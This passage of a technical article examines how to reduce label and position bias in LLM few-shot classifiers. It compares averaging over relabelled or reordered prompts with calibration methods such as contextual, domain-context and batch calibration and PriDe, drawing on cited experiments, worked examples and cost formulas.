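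Agreement between relabelled runs should be better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between identical runs, because a model that always answers A will agree with itself whenever the prompt stays the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested agreement between repeated runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions and found a rank correlation with correctness of only 0.31. Relabelled runs can still all agree on the same wrong class.

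An AUROC between 0.65 and 0.80 is good enough for deciding which answers a person should check first, but too low for accepting every unanimous answer unchecked, at least with models as weak as these.

### Permuting the labels or repeating the prompt

Repetition alone cannot explain the gains that Khan and colleagues found when they averaged over several orders. They read the probabilities directly, without sampling, so repeating the same prompt would have given essentially the same numbers each time. When answers are sampled, part of the benefit might come from repetition, because an average over several orders is also an average over several runs.

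Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared permutation and repetition at the same budget. They asked six open models to grade stories and news summaries against a rubric, a list that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Their permutations reordered the list but kept each score with its description, which changes the position of a class but not its label name.

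Each text's score was the average of ten judgments. The balanced set used the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse, the random set used ten random orders, and the fixed set repeated the usual order ten times. The scores were then correlated with human ratings. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the balanced set did detectably better than the fixed set, raising the correlation by 0.018 to 0.083. The fixed set never did detectably better than the balanced one. The gains were generally largest in the models with the strongest position preferences.

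This comparison favours permutation because the models ran at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt rarely changes the score. Xu and colleagues found that repetition captured only 8% of the improvement from the ten balanced orders. Varied judgments also help in a way unrelated to bias, because their average can fall between two whole numbers and so track human ratings more finely. When Qwen3.5-9B ran at higher temperatures, its correlation with human ratings on the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position preference did not shrink. A classifier that has to pick one class does not benefit from finer scores in this way.

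*GYROval* (2026) reports an older test in which the repeated runs did involve sampling. The test permuted the positions of the answers that a model had to judge. At equal cost, GPT-4 reached 60.9% agreement with repeated samples alone and 62.5% when part of the budget was spent on permuted positions. ChatGPT reached 55.6% and 58.7%. Both differences are small but favour permuting.

There is also a general reason to prefer new assignments to repeated ones. Suppose the classifier uses m different assignments and runs each of them n times. If the assignments are random, the variance of the averaged score is

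```
V_assignment / m  +  V_sampling / (m × n)
```

where the first V measures how much the score changes between assignments and the second how much it changes when the same prompt runs again. Repetition reduces only the second term, while a new assignment reduces both. With twelve runs and both variances equal to 1, repeating one assignment twelve times leaves a variance of 1.08. Four assignments with three runs each leave 0.33, and twelve different assignments leave 0.17. *GYROval* gives an example of how little repetition can add: in a model fitted by Žatuchin, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365.

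Balanced and random orders gave almost the same correlations with human ratings in the rubric experiment. The differences were at most 0.015, and in 10 of the 12 combinations they were within the margin of error. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from combining different orders rather than from exact balance. But ten random orders also cancel about two thirds of a position preference, so cancelling the preference may still explain part of the gain.

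Many decisions can change even when the correlation changes little. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, switching from the fixed to the balanced set changed the top response for 15% to 41% of the prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the weakest position preference, the top response changed for 21% to 38% of the prompts. Some of these changes may occur only because averaging breaks ties, which are common among whole-number scores.

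### Incomplete sets

A full cycle takes many runs when there are many classes, but a few runs often give most of its benefit. In the rubric experiment, three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%.

Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, needed even fewer. They trained a model to write short profiles of users, and a second model judged each profile by ranking a list of candidates. They averaged the judge's scores over one to four random orders of the candidates. On one of their tasks, the final accuracy was 79.0% with one order, 80.9% with two and 81.0% with three or four. The other tasks showed the same pattern. However, errors in single scores matter less in training than in classification, because they partly cancel over thousands of training examples, whereas a classifier has to get each input right using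 only the runs for that input.

Averaging over two label orders can also do worse than using one. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, studied tasks in which a text can have several labels at once. The prompt listed all the labels and ended with one blank for each, which LLaDA-8B-Base filled with yes or no. The model had an extreme preference for the first position. It put "yes" in the first blank for 99.4% of the online comments in GoEmotions (28 emotion labels) and for every news article in Reuters (20 topics). Kumar randomly shuffled the label list and averaged the scores over the different orders. The table gives micro-F1, which pools all the yes/no decisions, and macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight.

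| Orders averaged | GoEmotions, micro | GoEmotions, macro | Reuters, micro | Reuters, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 20.9 |
| 8 | 16.4 | 11.4 | not given | not given |

On Reuters, the single order got its high micro-F1 by luck. The model automatically answered "yes" in the first blank, which belonged to "earn", and this was often right because that topic applies to about 40% of the articles. Permuting the list moved rarer topics into the first blank. Macro-F1 rose from 10.9 to 19.3, which suggests that averaging improved predictions for most labels.

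Luck does not explain the drop on GoEmotions, where the first label, "admiration", applied to about 5% of comments. Kumar attributes the drop to using only two random orders, which are too few to cancel the model's preference for the first blank. Each of the two labels that come first may get half of that blank's advantage. If half is still enough to produce a "yes", nearly every comment would get two wrong labels instead of one. With more orders, each label's share would be too small to change the answer.

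Choosing a single best class is less vulnerable to this failure because only one class can be selected. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, using two orders worked better on average than using one at every precision at which the models still worked. When an input can have several labels, Kumar prefers to ask a separate yes/no question about each label. This takes as many runs as a full cycle and removes the effect of list order. With the same model, it raised macro-F1 to 15.1 on GoEmotions and 38.2 on Reuters.

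If the budget allows only m of the K relabellings, it is better to take m different steps of the cycle than m independent random assignments. Different steps never give a class the same name twice. If the preference is constant and the program averages log-probabilities, the typical size of what remains, as a share of the preference in a single run, is

```
random steps of the cycle:  sqrt( (1/m) × (K - m)/(K - 1) )
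independent assignments:    sqrt( 1/m )
```

The first line is the standard formula for the mean of a sample drawn without replacement.

| Classes | Relabellings run | Left with steps of the cycle | Left with independent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 58% | 71% |
| 4 | 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 77 | 10 | 30% | 32% |

With four classes, the fourth relabelling removes as much as a third of the original preference, so stopping at three saves little computation and leaves a large bias if the preference is strong. With 77 classes, the two methods hardly differ, so the choice can depend on convenience. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) permuted the order of up to 160 candidates. With 160, accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between random seeds, so the particular orders mattered little.

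An incomplete set of relabellings also makes the model's preference for certain names harder to measure, because a common class gets some names more often than others. For example, the middle grade keeps its name when a scale is reversed. Ok and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the uneven contribution of the inputs that did not flip. Using equal numbers of each class also largely avoids the problem when the relabellings are steps of the cycle.

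### The cost of K runs

Without any reuse of computation, K relabellings cost K times as much as one prompt. Storing the K relabelled beginnings changes the calculation. Let P be the number of tokens in the instructions, label list and demonstrations, q the number in a new input, and N the number of inputs. The model then has to process

```
without storage:  K × (P + q) × N   tokens
with storage:     K × P  +  K × q × N   tokens
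```

Suppose the shop's prompt has 900 tokens before the message and the average message has 50. Without storage, the system processes 950 tokens per message for one prompt and 2,850 for three. With storage, it processes 150 tokens per message for three prompts, after 2,700 tokens of preparation. Three stored prompts therefore take much less processing than one prompt that the system processes from the beginning every time. For a system that already uses storage, the fairer comparison is with one stored prompt, which takes a third as much processing as three.

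Stored tokens still take up memory, and the model has to attend to them when it processes each new input. Commercial services usually charge for them at a reduced rate. If that rate were a tenth of the normal one, three stored prompts would cost as much as 420 ordinary tokens per message, which is less than half the price of one prompt without storage.

The preparation grows with the square of the number of classes, because every class needs at least one demonstration and every demonstration appears in all K versions. At 30 tokens per class, three classes require 270 stored tokens and 77 classes require about 178,000. Storage also doesn't reduce the computation for tokens that the model generates. Some frontier models write hundreds of hidden tokens before a one-digit answer, and running K relabellings multiplies that number by K.

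An engineer could save runs by stopping after the first one when the gap between the two leading options is wide and completing the cycle otherwise. With 16-bit weights, Khan and colleagues found that answers to the questions with the smallest gap flipped in 72% of order pairs for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one, compared with 0% and 2% for the questions with the largest gap. They did not test this stopping rule, and their 4-bit results show where it would fail. In the 4-bit copy of the smaller model, answers flipped in 51% of pairs even on the questions that had the widest gaps in the 16-bit model. A strong letter preference can make a wrong answer look certain, so it is best to check the rule against the full cycle on a sample first.

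### More runs or more precise weights

People who run a model on their own computer can also trade runs against the precision of the weights. Khan and colleagues measured the cost of a run by the amount of weight data the model has to read. With b bits per weight, K orders cost

```
K × (b + 0.25) / 16
```

runs of the 16-bit model. The extra quarter of a bit pays for a scaling factor that each group of 64 weights shares. One run costs 0.52 at 8 bits, 0.39 at 6 bits and 0.27 at 4 bits.

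Running two orders at 8 bits took about as much compute as running one at 16 bits and raised accuracy by 3.0 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger one. Two orders at 6 bits took 0.78 times the compute of one 16-bit run and raised accuracy by 4.1 and 3.2 points. Part of the gain at 6 bits is unexplained, because single orders also scored slightly higher at 6 bits than at 16.

Below 6 bits, giving up precision to run more orders is no longer worthwhile. Four orders at 4 bits used the equivalent of 1.06 runs at 16 bits and did no better than a single 16-bit run. In the smaller model, they scored 47.8%, while two orders at 6 bits scored 53.6% on a smaller budget. At 3 bits both models were close to chance, and running more orders did not help. Khan and colleagues recommend using 6-bit weights and spending any remaining budget on up to four orders. If the budget doesn't allow even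 one 6-bit run, they recommend a single run at 4 bits.

The exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for other models. Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest kind of rounding, and better methods lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits. They also counted all the weights at the reduced precision, although one large part of each model stayed at 16 bits. If all of that part has to be read, a 6-bit run reads about half as much weight data as a 16-bit run, rather than 0.39 times as much.

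If the computer processes all the orders of a question together, it reads the weights only once for the whole group. The extra orders require more computation but no more reading of the weights. In that case, Khan and colleagues advise averaging over four orders at any precision.

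## When averaging does not help

Averaging can change a prediction only if the input flips. When all K runs choose the same class, that class also wins the average, whichever rule combines the results. Any change in accuracy therefore comes from the flipping inputs:

```
gain in accuracy = F × (c - a)
```

Here F is the flip rate, c is the share of flipping inputs that the averaged prediction gets right, and a is the share of them that a single run gets right on average. With two classes, exactly one of the two runs is right on each flipping input, so a is one half. If 20% of reviews flip, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points when the averaged prediction gets 70% of them right, and falls by 2 points when it gets 40% right.

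The formula compares the average with a typical run. If one label assignment works much better than the others, averaging can be more accurate than a typical run but less accurate than that assignment alone. This is usually the case when the label names mean something.

### Names with a meaning of their own

Calling favourable reviews "negative" sets the demonstrations against the ordinary meaning of the word. To see what averaging does in this case, split the log-odds of "positive" over "negative" into three parts: d comes from the demonstrations, m from the ordinary meaning of the words, and b is a constant preference for one of them. If the model learns equally well from both prompts, swapping the names changes only the sign of d:

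```
usual assignment:    L0 =  d + m + b
swapped assignment:  L1 = -d + m + b
(L0 - L1)/2             =  d
```

Averaging removes the preference b, but it also removes m, which may be the model's best evidence. Suppose a favourable review has d = −0.2, m = +2.0 and b = +0.3. With the usual assignment, the log-odds are +2.1 and the model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.89. After averaging, the log-odds are −0.2 and the prediction is "unfavourable". In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Gao and Gao tested, the meaning of the label words accounted for about 2.5 of the average margin of 5.4, so averaging over the swap would have removed nearly half the margin.

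An early study, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models from several families, including GPT-3 and PaLM, follow swapped label names. Small models kept to the names' ordinary meanings, while large models could follow the demonstrations instead. The ability to learn unrelated names such as foo and bar also depended mainly on size. Instruction tuning strengthened this ability, but it strengthened reliance on ordinary meanings more. In the formula, d is close to zero for a small model, so averaging leaves almost nothing.

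More demonstrations do not fully solve the problem. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Rainforth and Gal, 2023) compared usual and flipped labels over 100 random sets of demonstrations per task. Even with the most demonstrations tested, models that had learned the task usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, corrupted a growing share of the labels in 16 demonstrations and scored the answers by the labels' original meanings. Going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered the average F1 score by 8.5 points for GPT2-Large and 17.9 for the larger GPT-J, which again suggests that larger models depend more on how inputs are paired with labels. In two-class tasks, where corrupting every label swaps the two, GPT-J's F1 fell from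 54.0 to 37.8. That score is hard to interpret because a model could reach it either by following the new meanings or by giving nearly every input the same label, which would score about 33 on a balanced set.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to cyclic relabelling in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*. They randomly permuted the label names on 27 classification datasets and tested models from the GPT, OPT and Llama 2 families. In their news example, sports articles became "world", world articles "business", business articles "technology" and technology articles "sports", which is one step of a four-class cycle. The models did worse on the permuted tasks because they relied on what the words already meant. A full cycle would combine the usual assignment with three such permutations, so three quarters of the runs would be harder than the original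 task.

A related test shows how this depends on model size, although it did not use a consistent relabelling. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and gave them simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. Shuffling the answers among the ten demonstrations made the two larger models less accurate but not the smallest. This suggests that the smallest model barely used the pairing of inputs and answers. But the ordinary version of that model was right only 5.3% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose.

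Averaging away a label's ordinary meaning can help when that meaning is misleading. Suppose a firm reserves "urgent" for safety faults, but its model applies the word to every angry message. Here m pushes predictions toward the wrong label, so removing it would help. Renaming the class "safety fault" would have the same effect with a single run.

The usual way to make relabelling safe is to put the meaning in a description and use neutral names. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with the numbers 1 to 5, class words raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B by 1.3 points, and the names Option_1 to Option_5, each listed with its description, raised it by 6.5. The descriptions are probably important. When Jang and colleagues replaced the original names with arbitrary numbers whose meaning GPT-J had to learn from eight demonstrations, its average F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.40, a loss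 that averaging would have to make up before it could improve on the original names.

### Word labels that flipped most predictions

When Wang and colleagues replaced numeric labels with meaningful class words, Qwen3-8B's label-order flip rate rose by 59.5 percentage points, from about 13% to about 72%. This increase is hard to interpret because it varied widely between datasets and sets of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points.

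It is not clear what they reversed when the labels were words, because their supplement gives the reversed prompt only for numbers. According to its general description, they reversed both the label list and the demonstration labels, which for words would mean labelling hostile sentences "very positive". But the program may only have listed the words in the opposite order and left each one with its class. According to the supplement, they translated every answer from the reversed run by its position, so that the fifth grade became the first. If the words had kept their classes and the program still looked them up in the original order, it would have turned a correct "very positive" into "very negative", and the flips would have come from the translation rather than the model.

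Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. It combined word labels with one demonstration per class and a minimal instruction that left out the list of labels. The flip rate was between 82% and 84% in all four models tested (Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Granite-4-8B). A model that ignored the swap would flip on every input except those it called neutral. The two two-class tasks had no neutral label. If neutral made up a fifth of the answers in the two five-grade tasks and a third in the three-grade task, such a model's average flip rate across the five tasks would be about 85%. The measured rates were close to this, but a translation error would also leave only the neutral answers unchanged.

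A very high flip rate can have two causes that need different fixes, so an engineer who finds one should read a few raw answers. If the prompt swapped the label words and the model kept using their ordinary meanings, the relabelling was unsuitable. If the prompt only moved the words, the program is at fault. In both cases, averaging the runs would mostly cancel out the model's judgement.

Meaningful label names can still be rotated through the positions in the list if each name stays with its class. Averaging then reduces the model's preference for certain positions, but not its preference for the word "positive", which favours the same class in every run.

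### Averaging a scale with its reversal

Wang and colleagues also tried averaging directly. They took Qwen3-8B's answers under the usual number scale and the reversed one, converted both to the original grades, averaged them and rounded the average. Accuracy fell by a mean of 1.1 points over five datasets. This is weak evidence of harm, because the standard deviation between datasets and sets of demonstrations was 1.9 points. It is also weak evidence about cyclic relabelling, because the procedure differed from it in two important ways.

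One difference is that it averaged grades instead of probabilities. The table shows the effect on some pairs of answers on a five-grade scale, where 5 means "very positive" for the first answer and "very negative" for the second.

| Answers in the two runs | Grade in the usual run | Grade in the reversed run, translated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, then 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 (very positive) |
| 5, then 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 (neutral) |
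| 4, then 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 (neutral) |
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 (neutral) |
| 3, then 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (neutral) |

If the model answers k in both runs, the answer counts as k in one and 6 − k in the other, and the average is always 3. A model that answers 5 to everything would therefore appear to rate every sentence neutral. In the two-class tasks, a repeated answer gives grades 1 and 2, whose average of 1.5 rounds up to 2. Every flipped input is then assigned to the second class, which was "hate" in one dataset and "offensive" in another, so the model's preference for a number ends up favoring that class.

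The other difference is that two of the five assignments are not enough to balance the names. "Neutral" is called 3 in both runs, so any preference for or against that number affects it in full. Averaging log-probabilities would not fix this. Suppose the model adds 2 to the log score of whichever class is called 5. "Very positive" gets this bonus in one run and "very negative" in the other, so each gets an average bonus of 1, while the three middle grades get nothing. The averaged classifier would lean towards both extremes, whereas averaging the grade numbers would pull predictions towards neutral.

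Ok and colleagues worked out, in general, the bias that remains when each order of the options in a multiple-choice question is paired with its reverse. An option at A moves to D, and one at B moves to C, so each option gets the average of the model's preferences for the two letters it has held. The table gives these preferences as amounts added to the log score.

| Preference for A, B, C, D | After averaging with the reversal | After all four rotations |
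|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Averaging over a label assignment and its reverse cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters, A and D. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the scores that models had produced on MMLU. Adding a preference for the first two letters over the last two left every averaged answer unchanged, but an added preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. In the models' own preferences on four-option benchmarks, about half of the variation between letters remained on average after this pairing.

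A reversal can still be a good choice for a long scale because it needs only two runs and, unlike most rotations, keeps the grades in order. An engineer can first measure the model's bias toward each number on a small sample. If the bias rises or falls steadily along the scale, the reversal will remove most of it, as long as the program averages log-probabilities and not grade numbers.

### Preferences that depend on the pairing

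Averaging works only if the model's preference among label names is the same in every version of the prompt, so it fails when the preference depends on which class has which name. For example, a model may favour the class "bug report" when it is labelled B, because "bug" starts with that letter. If this adds 1.5 to the class's log score in one of three versions, the class keeps an advantage of 0.5 after averaging. With K classes, a full cycle of relabellings divides such a bonus by K, but cancels it only if every class gets an equal bonus from some name.

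Nobody has measured how common these pairings are in few-shot classifiers, but the multiple-choice results of Ok and colleagues suggest that a single fixed preference is too simple a description. They used Zheng and colleagues' PriDe correction to estimate one fixed letter preference and remove it from every answer. This would have eliminated the flips if that preference had been their only cause and the estimate had been exact, but 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The remaining flips could come from question-specific preferences or from errors in the estimate, and the experiment does not separate the two.

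The order of the options also mattered beyond the letter each one received. Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four options for some models and benchmarks. The flip rate rose from 37.7% over the four rotations to 47.2% over all 24 orders. About one in ten questions that never flipped in the rotations flipped in another balanced set of four orders. An engineer can check for this by averaging over a second balanced set and counting how many averaged answers change. If many do, averaging over more orders may help.

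Averaging can't help when the input text has no effect on the model's probabilities. If a model answers A to every input for this reason, each class gets the same average and the result is a tie. Khan and colleagues saw something close to this in their 3-bit models, which scored near chance whatever the number of orders.

Even when a model always gives the same answer, its probabilities may still contain information about the class. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9999 under one assignment of two names and 0.9998 under the other. The log-odds are 9.21 and 8.52, and half their difference is +0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.59 for the class called A in the first assignment. A service that returns only text or rounds probabilities to three decimals would hide this difference. Guo and Yuan restored accuracy in most of their collapsed cases by subtracting a constant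 from the log-odds, so the log-odds usually still contained the information.

An engineer can tell the two situations apart by comparing the averaged log-odds of favourable reviews with those of unfavourable ones, as when screening label names. If the two sets do not differ, more relabellings won't help, and the engineer needs to change the label names, the demonstrations or the model.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

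Averaging removes the preference for a letter but leaves the model's own judgement, which may be wrong. Suppose that, without any preference, a model would give the message "Where is my parcel?" a probability of 0.5 for complaint, 0.4 for question and 0.1 for praise. The correct answer is "question". Suppose also that the model's preference gives the letter A a weight of 0.6 and the other two letters 0.2 each. Across three versions of the prompt, with a different class called A in each, the model answers "question" when that class is called A and "complaint" in the other two. The average is "complaint", so averaging loses the one right answer, which was due to the letter.

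Ok and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared PriDe with a form of averaging that multiplies each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order. This ranks the options the same way as their mean log-probability. The table covers their benchmarks that have at least three options.

| | No correction | PriDe | Averaging with the reversal | PriDe, then averaging |
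|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Questions that stopped flipping (%) | | 3.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Questions that started flipping (%) | | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in the share of questions answered consistently but wrongly (points) | | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

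Averaging with the reversal stopped the models' answers from flipping on 15.9% of the questions, but on 38.8% of these the models settled on a wrong option. This accounts for the 6.2-point rise in consistent errors, which is more than twice the gain in accuracy. On the other 61%, the models settled on the right option, but this raised accuracy much less than one might expect because they had already answered many of these questions correctly in some orders.

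For 90% of the questions that became consistently wrong, averaging selected the wrong option that the model had already chosen most often across the orders. About 38% had been wrong in every rotation before averaging, with the model choosing different wrong options, so averaging did not reduce accuracy on them.

Averaging makes the errors harder to notice. Before averaging, a prediction that changes between runs can be recognised as unreliable. Averaging leaves one answer per input, so a program that stores only that answer loses the warning. The questions that became consistently wrong had smaller gaps between the two leading options in the original order than those that became consistently right, and much smaller gaps than those that had been consistently wrong from the start. It is therefore worth storing the individual runs and having a person check inputs with narrow gaps, although this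 will still miss many of the errors on which the model was confident all along.

Consistency has some value even when accuracy barely improves, because a team using a test to choose between two models wants the same model to score higher under every order of the options. In the uncorrected results, the order changed which model scored higher in 15.4% of comparisons. Averaging with the reversed order reduced this to 10.6%, while PriDe left it at 15.4%, although both methods narrowed the accuracy gap between letters by similar amounts. Applying PriDe before averaging narrowed that gap further but did not clearly improve the rankings.

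### Models that rarely flip

Averaging helps little when a model is nearly always right, because few inputs can flip. In a two-class task with 98% accuracy, at most 4% of the inputs can flip. If the average got 61% of these right, accuracy would rise by 0.04 × (0.61 − 0.50), or about 0.4 points, but this would take twice as many runs. Confirming such a small gain would take around 4,000 labelled inputs.

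Some current models are already close to this limit on familiar tests. In Ok and colleagues' test of closed models, gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer on only 3.6% of the 535 exam questions (about 19), and the changes looked like noise. gpt-5.6-terra changed its answer on 11.6%, and these changes also looked roughly like noise, since two runs in different orders disagreed on 6.7% of the questions, compared with 6.2% for two runs in the same order. Averaging could still reduce this noise, but the results give no reason to expect averaging over new orders to help more than averaging over repeated runs.

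A model that answers exam questions accurately may still be unstable on a task with more borderline cases, such as the five-grade scale, where even Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced clear flips. The flip rate therefore has to be measured on the task the classifier will perform.

A small flip rate can also matter when one class is rare. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 report a safety fault, and 1% of all messages flip between two label assignments. That is 100 messages, as many as the whole safety-fault class. If 60 of them are harmless messages that only one assignment classifies as safety faults, that assignment adds 60 false reports, while overall accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. The number of flips into and out of the rare class is therefore a better guide than the overall flip rate to whether averaging is worthwhile.

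## Correcting the label preference without averaging

Averaging takes K runs for every input. An engineer can instead estimate the label preference once and remove it from each prediction, which takes only one run for nearly every input. Most papers call this "calibration", although it corrects a bias and does not necessarily make the predicted probabilities more accurate.

### One threshold and four ways to set it

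With two label names, a correction of this kind moves the threshold on the label log-odds from zero to c, the estimated preference. With more names, the program divides each name's probability by an estimate r_k of the model's preference for that name and picks the largest result:

```
score_k(x) = p_k(x) / r_k
c          = log(r_1 / r_2)        for two names
```

Dividing is the right operation if the preference multiplies the probabilities. The four methods below differ only in how they estimate r_k.

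Suppose a classifier uses A for favourable and B for unfavourable. Two favourable reviews have log-odds of +3.0 and +2.4, and two unfavourable ones have +0.9 and +0.5, so the model answers A to all four. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, puts a content-free input such as "N/A" after the demonstrations and uses the resulting probabilities as r_k. It needs no data, but it does need one extra run per prompt. If the model gives A a probability of 0.65 for "N/A", c is log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

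Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, each random text is as long as an average input, and the method averages the probabilities over 20 such texts. About 50 unlabelled texts supplied enough words for a stable estimate. If the average probability of A is 0.78, c is 1.27.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the label preference from the real inputs. The method averages each label name's log-probability over a batch, which needs no extra runs because the classifier has to process those inputs anyway. For the four reviews, c is the average log-odds, 1.70.

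PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' method, runs a few inputs under all K assignments and, for each input, averages each name's log-probability over the assignments. With two names, the estimated preference for an input is half the sum of its two log-odds. Suppose the first review has log-odds of +3.0 under the usual assignment and +0.8 after the swap, and the last review has +0.5 and +2.9. The estimated preferences are then 1.9 and 1.7. PriDe averages the corresponding probabilities of A, 0.870 and 0.846, and the log-odds of that average is c = 1.80.

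| Method | c | Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | +3.00 | +2.40 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.62 | +2.38 | +1.78 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Domain-context calibration | 1.27 | +1.73 | +1.13 | −0.37 | −0.77 |
| Batch calibration | 1.70 | +1.30 | +0.70 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
| PriDe | 1.80 | +1.20 | +0.60 | −0.90 | −1.30 |

For 10,000 reviews, averaging over both assignments takes 20,000 runs. Contextual calibration takes 10,001, domain-context calibration 10,020 and batch calibration 10,000. PriDe takes 10,100 if it uses 100 reviews for its estimate.

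In the example, contextual calibration moves the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, so the model still answers A for one unfavourable review. The example's numbers are invented, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but this kind of error is common in real tests.

### What a content-free input misses

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* distinguishes three types of label bias. Contextual calibration can estimate two of them: the preference for the bare name (vanilla-label bias) and the effect of the prompt (context-label bias). It misses domain-label bias, the effect of words that are typical of the task, because the input it uses, "N/A", contains none of those words. For example, medical notes mostly describe people with health problems, so their ordinary vocabulary may push a model towards "sick" and away from "healthy", even for a patient who is well.

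Domain-label bias can be large. For a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J had no preference when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from the tweets. The table shows average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets (hate, irony and offensive language) with eight demonstrations.

| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
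|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

These tasks had an unusually strong domain-label bias. Over a wider range of datasets, domain-context calibration still improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. Both models are now outdated, and the sizes of these gains are weak evidence of how much the method would help current models.

"N/A" is also an imperfect measure of the other two types, because it is not quite neutral. After a correction based on "N/A", GPT-J was biased towards "positive" on three sets of reviews, and a longer string of "N/A"s increased the bias. Using a single random English word instead gave better results on average.

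Tasks that compare two texts cause a different problem. Zhou and colleagues studied QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match and "entailment" is a reasonable answer, so the model's choice no longer measures a preference for the word. Random words from the task also failed, perhaps because the model found accidental connections between them.

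Random words from the task may also carry information that the classifier should keep. If 90% of a shop's messages are complaints, the random texts will consist largely of words from complaints, and the model's preference for "complaint" will be partly justified. Dividing by the estimate removes the justified part too.

Without correction, GPT-J did better on the hate-speech tweets with the names X and Y than with "neutral" and "hate". After domain-context calibration, "neutral" and "hate" did best. Descriptive names can therefore lower a classifier's accuracy through a bias that a correction can remove, so the correction is worth trying before giving up the names.

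### The class mix of a batch

Batch calibration assumes that a fair classifier would have average log-odds of zero over the batch. This is reasonable when the classes are about equally common. In the example, favourable reviews average +2.7 and unfavourable ones +0.7. If a share p of the batch is favourable, the method sets

```
c = 2.7 × p + 0.7 × (1 - p) = 0.7 + 2p
```

When half the reviews are favourable, c is 1.7. When 90% are favourable, c is 2.5, so the favourable review with log-odds of +2.4 is labelled "unfavourable". If every review in the batch is favourable, c equals the average log-odds of that class, and roughly half the reviews get the wrong label.

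The same review can also get different labels in different batches, which would be hard to explain to a customer whose complaint went to the wrong department. Guo and Yuan note that the inventors of batch calibration consider this dependence on the batch the method's main limitation.

Zhou and colleagues offer two refinements. The first keeps a running average that includes each new batch, which steadies the threshold but does not help when the whole stream of inputs is unbalanced. The second subtracts the batch average multiplied by a strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction, and uses labelled examples to pick the strength that works best.

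PriDe does not need a balanced sample when the label names are neutral, because each sampled input appears once under every assignment and the effect of its content cancels out. The first review in the example is favourable, but on its own it gives an estimate of 1.9, close to the final 1.8. The effect does not fully cancel when the names have meanings of their own. A favourable review makes the model more likely to answer "positive" under both assignments, so a sample of mostly favourable reviews would make the model's preference for "positive" look too strong.

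### PriDe compared with rotation

Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with rotating the answer options on 20 models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama. The table gives the average changes in percentage points on the four-option questions of ARC-Challenge. Imbalance is again the standard deviation of the success rates across letters. The percentages after the name PriDe are the shares of questions used for the estimate.

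| Method | Runs per question | Imbalance, no demonstrations | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Imbalance, five demonstrations | Accuracy, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | −3.7 | +0.7 |
| PriDe, 40% | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | −5.2 | +2.1 |
| PriDe, 80% | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 | −6.2 | +3.6 |
| All four rotations | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | −6.1 | +4.5 |

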